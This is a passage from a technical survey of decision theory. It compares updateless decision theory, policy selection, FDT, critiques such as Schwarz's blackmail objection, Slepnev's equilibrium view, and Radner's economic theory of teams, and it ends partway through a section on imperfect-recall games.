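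- Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or button B, and both get $100 if they press different buttons.
- One person wakes up on two consecutive days with amnesia, once in a red room and once in a blue one, and gets $100 for pressing different buttons on the two days.
- One person wakes up in a red or a blue room and presses a button. A predictor works out what the person would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and the person gets $100 if the buttons differ.

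All three forms are the numbered-copies problem with colours instead of numbers, and the policy "press A in red, B in blue" solves them. The second form needs the amnesia, because a person who remembered pressing A yesterday could press B today. In the third form, only one person acts, and the predictor has nothing to gain or lose.

### A game about two predicted chances

Another commenter offered a problem with one agent and no amnesia. The agent will learn a mathematical quantity O, which it thinks equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor who knows the agent's code but not the value of O works out p₀, the chance that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and p₁, the chance that it does so if O is 1. The agent's utility is

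p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)².

So it wants p₀ to be high, but pays a heavy penalty if its behaviour depends on O.

If the agent can't randomise, it has four policies. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 0 is worth 0. Taking action 1 only when O is 0 is worth −99, and taking it only when O is 1 is worth −100. Always taking action 0 is locally optimal, because changing the action at just one value of O would leave the agent 99 or 100 worse off. An agent that is sure it takes action 0 at one value of O should therefore take action 0 at the other value too.

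The trap disappears if the agent can choose any probability between 0 and 1. For a fixed p₁, the utility has slope 1 − 200(p₀ − p₁) in p₀, so the best reply is to set p₀ to p₁ + 0.005, or to 1 if that would exceed 1. For a fixed p₀, the best reply is to set p₁ equal to p₀. Starting from zero, the agent raises p₀ to 0.005, then raises p₁ to match, then raises p₀ to 0.01, and so on:

| | p₀ | p₁ | Utility |
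|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After revising p₀ | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| After revising p₁ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| After revising p₀ again | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| After 200 revisions of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No other pair of probabilities is stable, because whenever the two are equal and below 1, the agent gains by raising p₀ a little.

The commenter had claimed that intervening on one output isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. This is right for an agent with only two actions, but an agent that can randomise, and whose beliefs about its own behaviour are correct, won't get stuck at "both 0". Slepnev's rooms are a stronger case for comparing policies. Someone who tosses a fair coin in each room averages $50 and can't improve by changing their choice in only one room, though a better policy would earn $100.

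### Soares's weaker claim

Soares agreed that he and Yudkowsky had been wrong to limit the difference to dilemmas with several agents. He suggested instead that policy selection matters only in problems that one can *transform* into multi-agent problems in which the agents must coordinate logically before they make their observations in order to win. He asked himself whether all the instances of him would need to get together beforehand, or whether each could "wing it" after seeing its own observation.

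He put Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in the second group. The agent sees $1,000 in one box, and sees either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this version and put the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The four policies then compare as follows:

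| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only that box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only that box | Take only that box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only that box | $10,010 |

An updateless agent can find the best output for each input without knowing its output for the other, so its instances don't need to agree on anything beforehand. This is true even though the average payoff can't be split into a separate term for each input. When the second box is empty, taking both boxes adds $10 to the average if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box, and $990 if it wouldn't. When the second box is full, taking only that box adds at least about $979,000, whatever the agent would do on seeing an empty one.

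Soares's weaker claim is probably true, but largely because of how he defined his terms. An agent with two possible inputs can always count as two agents, one for each input. If "multi-agent" then means that these two must coordinate to win, his claim is nearly the same as the claim that policy selection matters when choosing outputs separately isn't enough. It still improves on the footnote, because it focuses on how the payoff depends on the outputs rather than on how many people are in the story.

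### Three columns for each theory

Issa Rice had read many papers and posts on these theories and was still unsure how UDT differed from FDT. Posting as riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, he or she sorted them by three properties: what the agent ranks, whether it updates on its observation, and what kind of supposition it makes about its choice. Most of the theories share the form

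the option that maximises Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(outcome = oⱼ | …),

where the oⱼ are the possible outcomes. They differ in what the options are and what goes after the bar:

| Theory | Ranks | Updateless | Supposition | What goes after the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | Actions | Yes | Logical | Uses M(X, Y, E) instead |
| UDT1.1 | Policies | Yes | Logical | Uses M(f, E) instead |
| FDT, action version | Actions | Yes | Logical | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) |
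| FDT, policy version | Policies | Yes | Logical | true(FDT(P, x) = π) |
| Timeless decision theory | Actions | No | Logical | OBS = x, true(TDT(P, x) = a) |
| Causal decision theory | Actions | No | Causal | OBS = x, do(ACT = a) |
| Evidential decision theory | Actions | No | Conditional | OBS = x, ACT = a |

OBS = x means that the agent has observed x, and ACT = a means that it performs act a. A "true" introduces a statement the agent supposes to be true. The two M terms are McAllister's notation for the mathematical intuition. The original table also includes UDT2, a later idea of Dai's that seems to rank whole algorithms, and logical decision theory, an umbrella term that does not specify the first two properties.

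UDT1 and timeless decision theory differ only in whether they update, and riceissa distinguishes them with counterfactual mugging, where UDT1 pays and timeless decision theory refuses. The only difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 is that UDT1 ranks actions and UDT1.1 ranks policies, and the numbered-copies problem distinguishes them. No single problem distinguishes both pairs, which is good evidence that updatelessness and policy selection are different things.

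The policy version of FDT returns a policy, which the agent applies to the observation x to get an action. A later reader questioned the place of x in the formulas, and the author came to doubt that the agent needs x when it supposes that it follows a policy π. If it doesn't, the supposition can be written as true(FDT(P) = π), and the agent uses x only to look up its action. This agrees with Dai's instruction to put the input aside until the search for a policy is over.

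The column for suppositions hides a disagreement about whether to condition or intervene. Dai said in the comments that he preferred to condition on a statement such as "source code X outputs policy Y", using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. He found this simpler than FDT's interventions on a graph and knew of no compelling argument for them. Soares said this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Abram Demski suggested splitting the column in two, one for causal versus evidential reasoning and one for whether the agent reasons about logical facts. The disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed to rank policies.

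### Choosing a policy while updating

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a theory that both ranks policies and updates, which none of the theories in the table does. The agent alternates between acting and observing in an environment whose hidden state s may influence both the agent's actions and its observations. In a one-step problem, an evidential agent considering action a assigns the hidden state probability P(s | a), while a causal agent keeps P(s).

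An evidential agent with several steps ahead of it can treat either its next action alone or its entire policy as evidence about s. In both cases it estimates the reward that will follow its history so far, so it takes past observations as given.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the one-step case with a parasite that makes people fond of cats, so that stroking a kitten is evidence of infection. Suppose an agent will see a medical test result today and meet a kitten tomorrow. If it treats its whole policy as evidence, planning to stroke the kitten makes a bad result today more likely. If it treats only today's action as evidence, tomorrow's plan has no such effect. Everitt and colleagues found only one natural extension of causal theory, because a causal agent treats neither its policy nor its action as evidence about hidden facts such as whether it is infected.

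MacDermott and colleagues put the distinction into a diagram. In an ordinary causal graph, the agent's decision D is one variable among others. They give D a parent, D̃, which stands for the rule that takes the agent from observations to decisions. An accurate prediction then depends on D̃. Evidential theory conditions on D and the observation, causal theory intervenes on D and conditions on the observation, and FDT intervenes on D̃ without conditioning on anything:

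- Evidential: E(U | D = d, Obs = o)
- Causal: E(U | do(D = d), Obs = o)
- Functional: E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

In the graph for FDT, an intervention on the agent's rule also changes the rule of anyone running the same code. MacDermott and colleagues then let each kind of reasoning come in an updating and an updateless form, and list what the six resulting theories do:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
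|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updating FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The updateless theories choose differently from the others in the transparent boxes problem. The twin dilemma shows that updatelessness is not enough for cooperation. The updateless causal agent chooses a whole rule but believes it can't affect its twin's rule, so it defects, much as it pays up in retro blackmail.

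MacDermott and colleagues argue that to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must both choose D̃ instead of D and stop conditioning on its observation. If it only chose D̃, the full box in front of it would still determine its choice. They found it hard to think of a reasonable problem in which choosing D̃ instead of D makes a difference to an agent that still updates, so they prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

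This does not rule out UDT1, even though UDT1 doesn't choose a whole policy. D is a physical act, whereas UDT1 chooses what its program returns for the input wherever the program runs, including in a predictor's model. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that FDT, as published, also chooses the output for the current observation, and they warn against confusing this with updating. For simplicity, they treat FDT as choosing the whole rule. Their table therefore has one row for the theories that UDT1 and UDT1.1 represent, and none of its three problems would distinguish the two.

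### Policies as notation

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 LessWrong post, divides decision theories more finely. It separates the rule for scoring a gamble, the rule for what to suppose when considering an option, and the relation between choices made at different times, with the list of available plans as a further ingredient. On this scheme, updateless and resolute agents differ even where they behave alike. A resolute agent updates its beliefs but carries out a plan it made earlier, while an updateless agent chooses its policy from a standpoint before the observation, whether or not it made a plan at the time.

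An updateless agent's choice also depends on how it scores policies. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying loses $100 on one side of the coin and gains Z dollars on the other. An agent that maximises expected money pays when Z is above $100. An agent that starts with $1,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth pays when 900 × (1,000 + Z) exceeds 1,000², which requires Z to be above about $111. A risk-averse agent that gives the better outcome a weight of ¼ instead of ½ pays when Z is above $300. If Z is $250, the first two agents pay and the third refuses, though all three compare the same policies from the same standpoint.

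The post calls describing the options as policies "a matter of notation", meaning that it doesn't commit the agent to anything in advance. A causal agent that intervenes at the moment of choice still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if it lists its options as policies. This is a useful warning, but in Slepnev's rooms, ranking policies differs from ranking outputs in more than notation.

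The post then arranges scoring rules and ways of making decisions in a large grid, whose entries include existing theories, theories with known difficulties, and combinations nobody has worked out. The updateless row covers agents that choose a whole policy in advance. UDT1 has no obvious place there, because it judges outputs from the earlier standpoint without choosing a policy. Twelve years after Soares and Fallenstein, the post still puts updatelessness and policy selection in the same row.

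### Ignoring what one can see

Some philosophers object to updateless choice itself, whether the agent ranks policies or actions. In his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why, as a referee, he hadn't recommended publishing the FDT paper as it stood. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane. "You are being blackmailed," he writes, and not being blackmailed isn't among your options.

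He makes the same complaint about the transparent boxes. Someone who can see $1,000,000 in the second box will get it whether or not they also take the $1,000. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. FDT's defenders say their agents end up richer, but he answers that this depends on who is being compared. Those who pay do better among people who have received the threat, but those who would refuse may do better among all the people a blackmailer might consider, because they receive fewer threats.

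A commenter argued in 2019 that people who follow FDT never receive the threat if predictors are perfect, and rarely do if predictors are merely good. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors, so such cases are possible. He also rejected average success across a population as a test of rational choice. He preferred to ask which theory gets better results in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them.

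Another defender of FDT wrote that when you read a blackmail note, you might be only the version of you in the blackmailer's prediction, and that your decision determines whether you are real or predicted. Soares and Fallenstein had claimed only that the agent acts *as if* it couldn't tell an observation from a prediction. Schwarz replied to the defender that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical. He understood the defender's idea but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

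In 2022 a commenter objected that FDT would often pay the $1. Suppose that people who would pay ("payers") receive the threat with probability a, and people who would refuse ("refusers") receive it with probability b. If the blackmailer demands d and exposure of the secret would cost H, a policy of paying costs a × d on average and a policy of refusing costs b × H. An updateless agent refuses only if b/a is less than d/H. If exposure would cost $100,000, the agent refuses a demand for $99,000 as long as refusers receive threats less than 99% as often as payers. It refuses a demand for $1 only if refusers receive threats less than one hundred-thousandth as often. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but FDT still refuses to pay $1 to a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

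Schwarz also gave an example in which nobody makes a prediction. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist in misery than not exist, and if FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having the child. The 2022 commenter replied that the father can't have faced the same choice, since his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz pointed out that the example specified only what you have reason to believe. The example is less clear than the blackmail case, because it depends on how closely the father's problem matches yours, and FDT has no agreed way to measure this.

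A reader of the blog suggested a more everyday example. In Schwarz's retelling, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if she had predicted that he would refuse. Under FDT, Fred would have $11 if he returned the $9 and $10 if he kept it, so he should return it. But he already has $20 in his wallet, and nothing he does on Friday can turn it into $10. Schwarz's objection is easier to see here because there is no million-dollar prize making one answer attractive.

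One can defend updateless choice by giving up the claim that it describes what is rational after the observation. Almost everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do so before the blackmailer makes a prediction. A later writer proposed treating the subject as the study of such commitments, including those you would have wanted to make but never did. Schwarz had already granted that an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of decisions should consider how others will respond to its dispositions. He suggested that the engineer could build a vengeful causal agent, which would refuse blackmail because it would rather both sides suffer than give in. But this changes what the agent wants, whereas UDT is supposed to be a way of pursuing the goals an agent already has.

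Choosing a policy instead of an output doesn't answer Schwarz's objection. The blackmail case depends on the program's response to one threat, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 refuse under exactly the same conditions. With the transparent boxes, both leave the visible $1,000 behind. UDT1.1 does help with one of his more technical questions, whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If it may not, it could choose an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. UDT1 leaves this to its mathematical intuition. In UDT1.1, every policy under comparison specifies the output for every input, so the agent doesn't have to decide which outputs to hold fixed.

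## The agent's instances as players with one payoff, 2018

In standard game theory, each player compares their own options while holding everyone else's strategy fixed. Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) connects this with updateless choice by treating the agent at each input as a separate player, who chooses only the output for that input. All the players have the same payoff, which is the prior expected utility of the policy their choices form.

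A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. When the players are one agent's inputs and share a payoff, an equilibrium is the same as a locally optimal policy. Slepnev claimed that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, "everyone using UDT" is an equilibrium and gives everyone the highest expected utility the game allows.

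### Good and bad equilibria

An ex ante optimal policy π* is an equilibrium. If the player at one input switches to another output, the result is another policy π′, and EU(π′) ≤ EU(π*) because π* is optimal. Since EU is also that player's payoff, the player gains nothing by switching.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this "obvious point" to a 1972 book by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner.

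An equilibrium need not be the best policy. Slepnev said that his idea covered the absent-minded driver, Dai's numbered copies and a puzzle by the LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh. Psy-Kosh's puzzle has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. Ten people in separate rooms all want to raise as much as possible for the same charity. An organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of the ten, picked at random, becomes a "decider", and on tails, nine do. Deciders learn only that they are deciders, and each says "yea" or "nay". If they all say yea, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree, it gets nothing.

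A group that always says nay raises $700, while one that always says yea raises ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550 on average. Both policies are equilibria because each decider does best by matching the others. Tails produces nine deciders and heads only one, so a decider should believe with probability 9/10 that the coin landed tails. If the others would say yea, saying yea has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. Saying nay has an expected value of 0.1 × 700 = $70, because on tails a lone nay causes disagreement, which raises nothing. If the others would say nay, the expected values are $700 for nay and $10 for yea.

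These figures use updated probabilities, which does no harm here. Each person has an even chance of becoming a decider whatever the policy, so updating just doubles what each option adds to the prior expected payoff. Updating does harm when a decider also assumes that all the deciders will answer alike. That person compares $910 with $700 and says yea, and a group that reasons this way raises $550 on average.

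Slepnev first said that UDT doesn't require assuming that other players use it, so a player can use it unilaterally. A reader objected that if everybody else in Psy-Kosh's puzzle has decided on "yea" for some reason, a lone "nay" is a mistake. The reader suggested that it would be more accurate to say a player is justified in assuming that the others use UDT. Slepnev agreed and added that he was very unsure about the whole idea.

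He liked this approach because people might be able to use it. For years he had said that nobody could apply UDT in real life, because an agent that reasons about "this algorithm" must prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. His replacement doesn't refer to the agent's own program. Players who all want the same thing should "follow the simplest Nash equilibrium maximizing everyone's expected utility", however their beliefs change during the game. The other players don't have to be copies of the agent, as long as they are rational enough, because they have no incentive to cheat. They do have to agree on which equilibrium is simplest when several tie, and the players who received a spade and a club had no such agreement.

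The prisoner's dilemma falls outside this rule, since each prisoner would like to exploit the other. Slepnev counted that as a sanity check on his idea, because cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma requires protection against cheating. He suggested one extension to players with different utility functions. If a group of players can jointly guarantee every member the highest payoff that member could get, they should do so. This covers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each, and someone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunters like the stag best, so they can both have their first choice. In the dilemma with boxes of money, each player's first choice is the $1,001,000 that goes to a lone defector, and they can't both have it.

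### Slepnev and Demski on the two button games

Abram Demski replied that players who decide unilaterally based on an equilibrium can end up in a poor one, so the idea seemed to him closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1. He compared it to Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, which defines a local optimality condition that every ex ante optimal policy meets, as do some inferior ones. Slepnev said his approach could solve the numbered-copies problem with some kind of tie-breaking. Demski asked whether tie-breaking wasn't what UDT1.1 added in the first place.

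Slepnev thought not, and gave two games to show the difference. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons, and can't communicate.

- If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.
- In the obedience game described earlier, an experimenter tells each player which button to press. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

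According to Slepnev, UDT1 can solve the first game, which requires the players to select an equilibrium, but it can't reach the only equilibrium of the second. He concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but isn't a method for selecting among them.

Demski disagreed on both games. Dai had described UDT1.1 as optimising the global strategy, and since every optimal global strategy is an equilibrium, choosing one selects an equilibrium. Demski thought UDT1 solved the first game only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, and that nothing in UDT1 would systematically produce that belief. In the second game, he expected a UDT1 agent to obey unless the two players' obedience was negatively correlated.

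Much of this depends on what a player assumes about the other player. The table gives the value of each option under three assumptions. q is the probability that the other player presses button 2 (in the first game) or obeys (in the second), regardless of what this player does. When the choices are correlated, r is the probability that the other player presses the same button as this player, a is the probability that the other obeys if this player obeys, and b is the probability that the other obeys if this player disobeys.

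| The other player's choice is | Game 1: press 1 | Game 1: press 2 | Game 2: disobey | Game 2: obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100(1 − q) | 200q | 100q | 100 + 400q |
| Correlated | 100r | 200r | 100b | 100 + 400a |
| Known only through proof | $100, if the inputs are the same | $200, if the inputs are the same | No provable value | No provable value |

In the first game, a player who holds the other's choice fixed presses button 2 only if q is above ⅓. If each player expects the other to press button 1, both press it, and both expectations are correct. Any positive probability r of a match prevents this outcome, provided r is the same for both buttons. So Demski was right that a correlation between the players' choices is what prevents it.

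Whether UDT1 has to assume the correlation depends on what its input contains. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev defined UDT1 as a search for proofs of how much utility follows if every instance that receives input X returns a given output. If Alice and Bob run the same program and receive the same input, supposing an output for X determines what both of them do, and running the world program shows that button 2 pays $200. UDT1.1 makes the same choice here, because with only one input, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an output.

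But suppose each player's input includes their name. Then assuming what the program returns to "Alice" doesn't directly imply anything about what it returns to "Bob". UDT1.1 compares four policies and finds that pressing button 2 under either name is worth $200. UDT1 needs some way to connect the two outputs. An agent with a halting oracle can do this because the argument from Löb's theorem that made the numbered copies fail also shows that Alice and Bob will press the same button, which is what they want here. An agent that guesses may get only $100. Slepnev's description doesn't specify whether the programs receive the names, so he and Demski may have had different games in mind.

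In the second game, obeying is the *dominant* choice, meaning that it is better than disobeying whatever fixed action the other player takes. Obeying always pays at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, so no correlation between the players' actions can make disobeying better. Demski's exception for negative correlation therefore covers only a tie, which occurs if the player is sure that exactly one of them will obey.

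Slepnev's proof-searching agent still gets stuck, because it can't prove what obeying yields when the other player may have received the opposite instruction.

A halting oracle does not help. Suppose the experimenter chooses the two instructions by separate tosses of a fair coin. By the argument from Löb's theorem, the agent proves that it presses the same button in response to either instruction. Always pressing button 1 wins $500 if both players were told to press it, $100 if one was, and nothing otherwise, for an average of ¼ × 500 + ½ × 100 = $175. Always pressing button 2 is worth the same. The agent finds these two options tied and never considers the policy of obeying, which is worth $500.

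The proof that obeying is dominant is very short, but the agent can't use it. The agent looks for a single value for each output, and dominance only compares outputs. Adding a rule to take dominant actions would make the agent defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better by $1,000 whatever the twin does. Dominance is safe to follow in the button game because the players share a payoff. If they start out disobeying and switch to obeying one at a time, each switch raises what both of them get.

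Demski eventually asked whether the players in the second game need UDT1.1 to ensure that they reach any equilibrium at all. They seem to need it if they rely on proof. Slepnev conceded that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might become fuzzier if UDT1 works with probabilities, and said the only way to find out was to formalise the mathematical intuition.

Slepnev's second game shows that UDT1.1 can help when there is no equilibrium to select, but his more general claim, that UDT1.1 isn't about selection, is too strong. In the first game with named players, "both press 1" and "both press 2" are each stable, and comparing whole policies picks the better one. Dai's rule takes the maximum over all policies, so it finds the best equilibrium whether or not there are others.

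Players with different utility functions may disagree about which equilibrium is best. Demski hoped they could be helped by a *cooperative oracle*, an imaginary device that gives agents consistent probabilities for one another's actions and favours the better equilibria. Slepnev had been excited about related devices years earlier, but had come to think that an oracle could achieve more than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma only if it had "a will of its own" and pulled the players towards outcomes good for all of them. He expected game theory to yield "a zoo of solutions" and wanted to identify the problems that decision theory can handle without game theory. A later post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, still treats equilibrium selection as a problem for UDT and raises the question of how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other.

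### The economic theory of teams

Economists had studied players who share a single payoff since the 1950s. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed to analyse organisations step by step, starting with a particularly simple kind, the *team*, whose members share a goal but control different actions and have different information. For example, a sales office and a factory may both want the firm to make money, but only the sales office knows the orders and only the factory knows the stock.

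Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, translates the terms of Radner's 1962 paper on teams into those of game theory, and they correspond closely to the terms used for UDT:

| Updateless decision theory | Radner's term | Game theory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Decision function | Strategy profile |
| Locally optimal policy | Person-by-person maximal decision function | Bayesian Nash equilibrium |
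| Ex ante optimal policy | Bayes decision function | Pareto efficient equilibrium of the team |

A team member can receive many different observations, whereas each player in Slepnev's reading has one input. The same policies are locally optimal in both cases. A member makes only one observation at a time, so if the other members' strategies are fixed, improving that member's strategy means improving its responses to individual observations.

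Radner asked when a policy that no member can improve alone must be the best one. His answer requires actions that are numbers from a continuous range, such as prices or quantities, and a payoff that is *concave* in all the members' actions together. Concavity means that if the team averages two combinations of actions, the payoff is at least the average of the two original payoffs. In Ui's statement of the theorem, the conditions are:

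- in almost every state of the world, the payoff is concave and differentiable in the members' joint actions;
- the expected payoff has a finite upper limit;
- the expected payoff is *locally finite* at the policy in question, so it stays finite when members move their strategies slightly in any direction that leads to a finite payoff.

The policy is ex ante optimal if it also meets the first-order condition, meaning that the slope of the expected payoff is zero for each member after each observation.

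The main idea of the proof is to move all the members at the same rate from a policy σ that meets the first-order condition towards any rival τ. The expected payoff along this path is a concave curve. Because the payoff is differentiable, the slope of the curve at σ is the sum of the slopes for the members moving one at a time, which are all zero. A concave curve that starts flat can never rise, so τ is no better than σ.

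Both concavity and differentiability matter. Suppose two people lift a table, and the payoff is the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave, but it has a kink wherever the two heights are equal. If both ends are on the floor, neither person can raise the payoff alone, but together they can. Now suppose each player picks a number between −1 and 1, and the payoff is the product of the two. This payoff is smooth, but it is concave only in each number separately, not in the two together. If both numbers are 0, neither player gains by changing theirs alone, but if both changed to 1, the payoff would rise from 0 to 1.

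The theorem explains a result from the game about two predicted chances, where the agent's utility was p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)². Because this function is concave in p₀ and p₁ together, an agent that can choose any probabilities can't get stuck at "both 0" the way an agent limited to 0 and 1 can.

Ordinary randomising doesn't give the button games this property. Let x and y be the probabilities that Alice and Bob press button 2 in the first game, and let u and v be the probabilities that they obey in the second. The average winnings are

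Game 1: 100 − 100x − 100y + 300xy

Game 2: 100u + 100v + 300uv.

The product terms curve upwards when both probabilities rise together, so neither payoff is concave. In the first game this even creates a third equilibrium, in which each player presses button 2 with probability ⅓ and they average about $67, less than if both had settled on button 1. The second game doesn't meet Radner's conditions either, but its only equilibrium is the best policy. His conditions are sufficient to rule out traps, but not necessary.

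More generally, Radner's theorem offers nothing beyond the separability condition when each player acts once, choosing from a finite list of outputs, and the players randomise independently. The average payoff is then linear in each player's own probabilities. It can be jointly concave only if it contains no products of different players' probabilities, which makes it a sum of separate terms. The theorem helps when outputs vary continuously, or when a predictor responds to the agent's probabilities in a suitably curved way.

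de Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, met this obstacle in networks of computers. Each computer in their example must run a task itself or pass it to another, and half a choice makes no sense. Replacing whole numbers with a continuous range may not help, because the best whole-number solution can be arbitrarily far from the best continuous one.

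They used *multimodularity*, a condition on functions of whole numbers that substitutes for convexity. They need convexity where Radner needs concavity because they minimise costs. Their result covers two players and three equally likely states, where one player can't tell the first state from the second and the other can't tell the second from the third. It gives a procedure that starts from a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best one, and finds the direction in which to look for the best.

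*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that Radner's local finiteness condition is too restrictive for some applications, and that Krainak, Speyer and Marcus replaced it with weaker assumptions in 1982. When the payoff is quadratic and concave and all the random quantities are normally distributed, the best policy is a linear function of what each member observes. However, according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding the best policy in general is NP-hard, so no known method always solves large cases in a reasonable time.

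Ui's own contribution was to apply these results to people with different goals. Some games have a *potential function*, which changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches action. Such a game has the same equilibria as a team whose common payoff is the potential. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential equal to $1,000 times the number of defectors, so the corresponding team does best when both players defect. Slepnev was right to leave the dilemma out of his scheme, because having the same equilibria as a team doesn't give two people a shared interest.

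Radner's theorem also assumes that the members' observations don't depend on their decisions. That holds for both button games but not for counterfactual blackmail, where the researcher's prediction of the agent's answer determines whether the agent receives a threat. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) extends the theory to problems in which earlier decisions affect later observations. It rewrites such a problem using reference probabilities under which the observations no longer depend on the decisions, and moves the decisions' influence into the cost the team minimizes. If the rewritten cost is convex in all the decisions together, a policy that meets each member's first-order conditions is again the best for the team. Because the rewritten cost includes the decisions' influence on observations, it may not be convex even if the original cost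 was.

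## Best policies and stable policies under imperfect recall, 2022 to 2026

Neither the button games nor the numbered copies meet the conditions of Radner's theorem. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, worked out what can happen to a single agent when no such conditions hold. They treat each policy as a point and its prior expected utility as a polynomial function of that point, so finding the best policy means finding the point where the polynomial is highest.

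### From a game to a polynomial

A decision problem with imperfect recall can be drawn as a tree. At each branching point, either chance or the agent picks a branch, and every path ends in a payoff. In game theory, an *information set* is a group of branching points that the agent can't tell apart. In UDT terms, all the points in one information set give the agent's program the same input.

A randomised policy gives each action at each information set a probability, and these probabilities are the coordinates of a point. The chance of reaching an ending is the product of the probabilities along its path. The prior expected utility is the sum of each ending's payoff times its chance, so it is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities. The polynomial multiplies probabilities from the same information set only if some path passes through that set more than once, as the driver's road does. Tewolde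 and colleagues follow Piccione and Rubinstein in calling this repeated passage *absentmindedness*.

For Dai's numbered copies, let p₁ be the probability that the program returns A on "1", and p₂ the probability that it returns A on "2". If the two random choices are independent, the copies pick different options with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), so each wins

10(p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

dollars on average. All their policies fit in a square, with the four deterministic ones at the corners.

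The translation also works in reverse. The polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, with each variable between 0 and 1, becomes a problem in which chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent chooses left or right at information set x, then at x again, then at y, and gets 4 if it went left every time. If chance picks the second, the agent chooses once each at x, y and z, and loses 6 if it always went left. All other paths give 0. If x, y and z are the probabilities of going left at each set, the agent's expected payoff equals the original polynomial. A method that found the best policy in every problem with imperfect recall could therefore maximise any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1.

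### What the agent believes and what it supposes

The ex ante optimal policy has the highest expected utility, and an agent can find it without any beliefs about which visit to an information set it is currently making. The other two solutions that Tewolde and colleagues study are *equilibria*. In these, an agent with a policy reaches an information set and considers whether to act differently there, holding its behaviour at all other information sets fixed. It still needs a view about its other visits to the same information set.

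A causal decision theorist assumes that only the present action changes, while an evidential decision theorist assumes that it adopts the same probabilities on every other visit as it does now.

The agent also needs beliefs about where it is. Tewolde and colleagues use two rules that go back to Piccione and Rubinstein, and that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analysed in a 2022 working paper:

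- *Generalised thirding* counts visits. The probability of being at a given branching point is the chance of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to the whole information set. This rule produced the driver's belief of 3/5 that he was at the first exit.
- *Generalised double halving* counts complete paths. The agent discards the paths that never pass through the information set and rescales the rest, and a path counts once however often it passes through.

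The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. On waking, a thirder gives heads probability 1/3 and a halfer gives it 1/2. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) explains that a double halfer still gives heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

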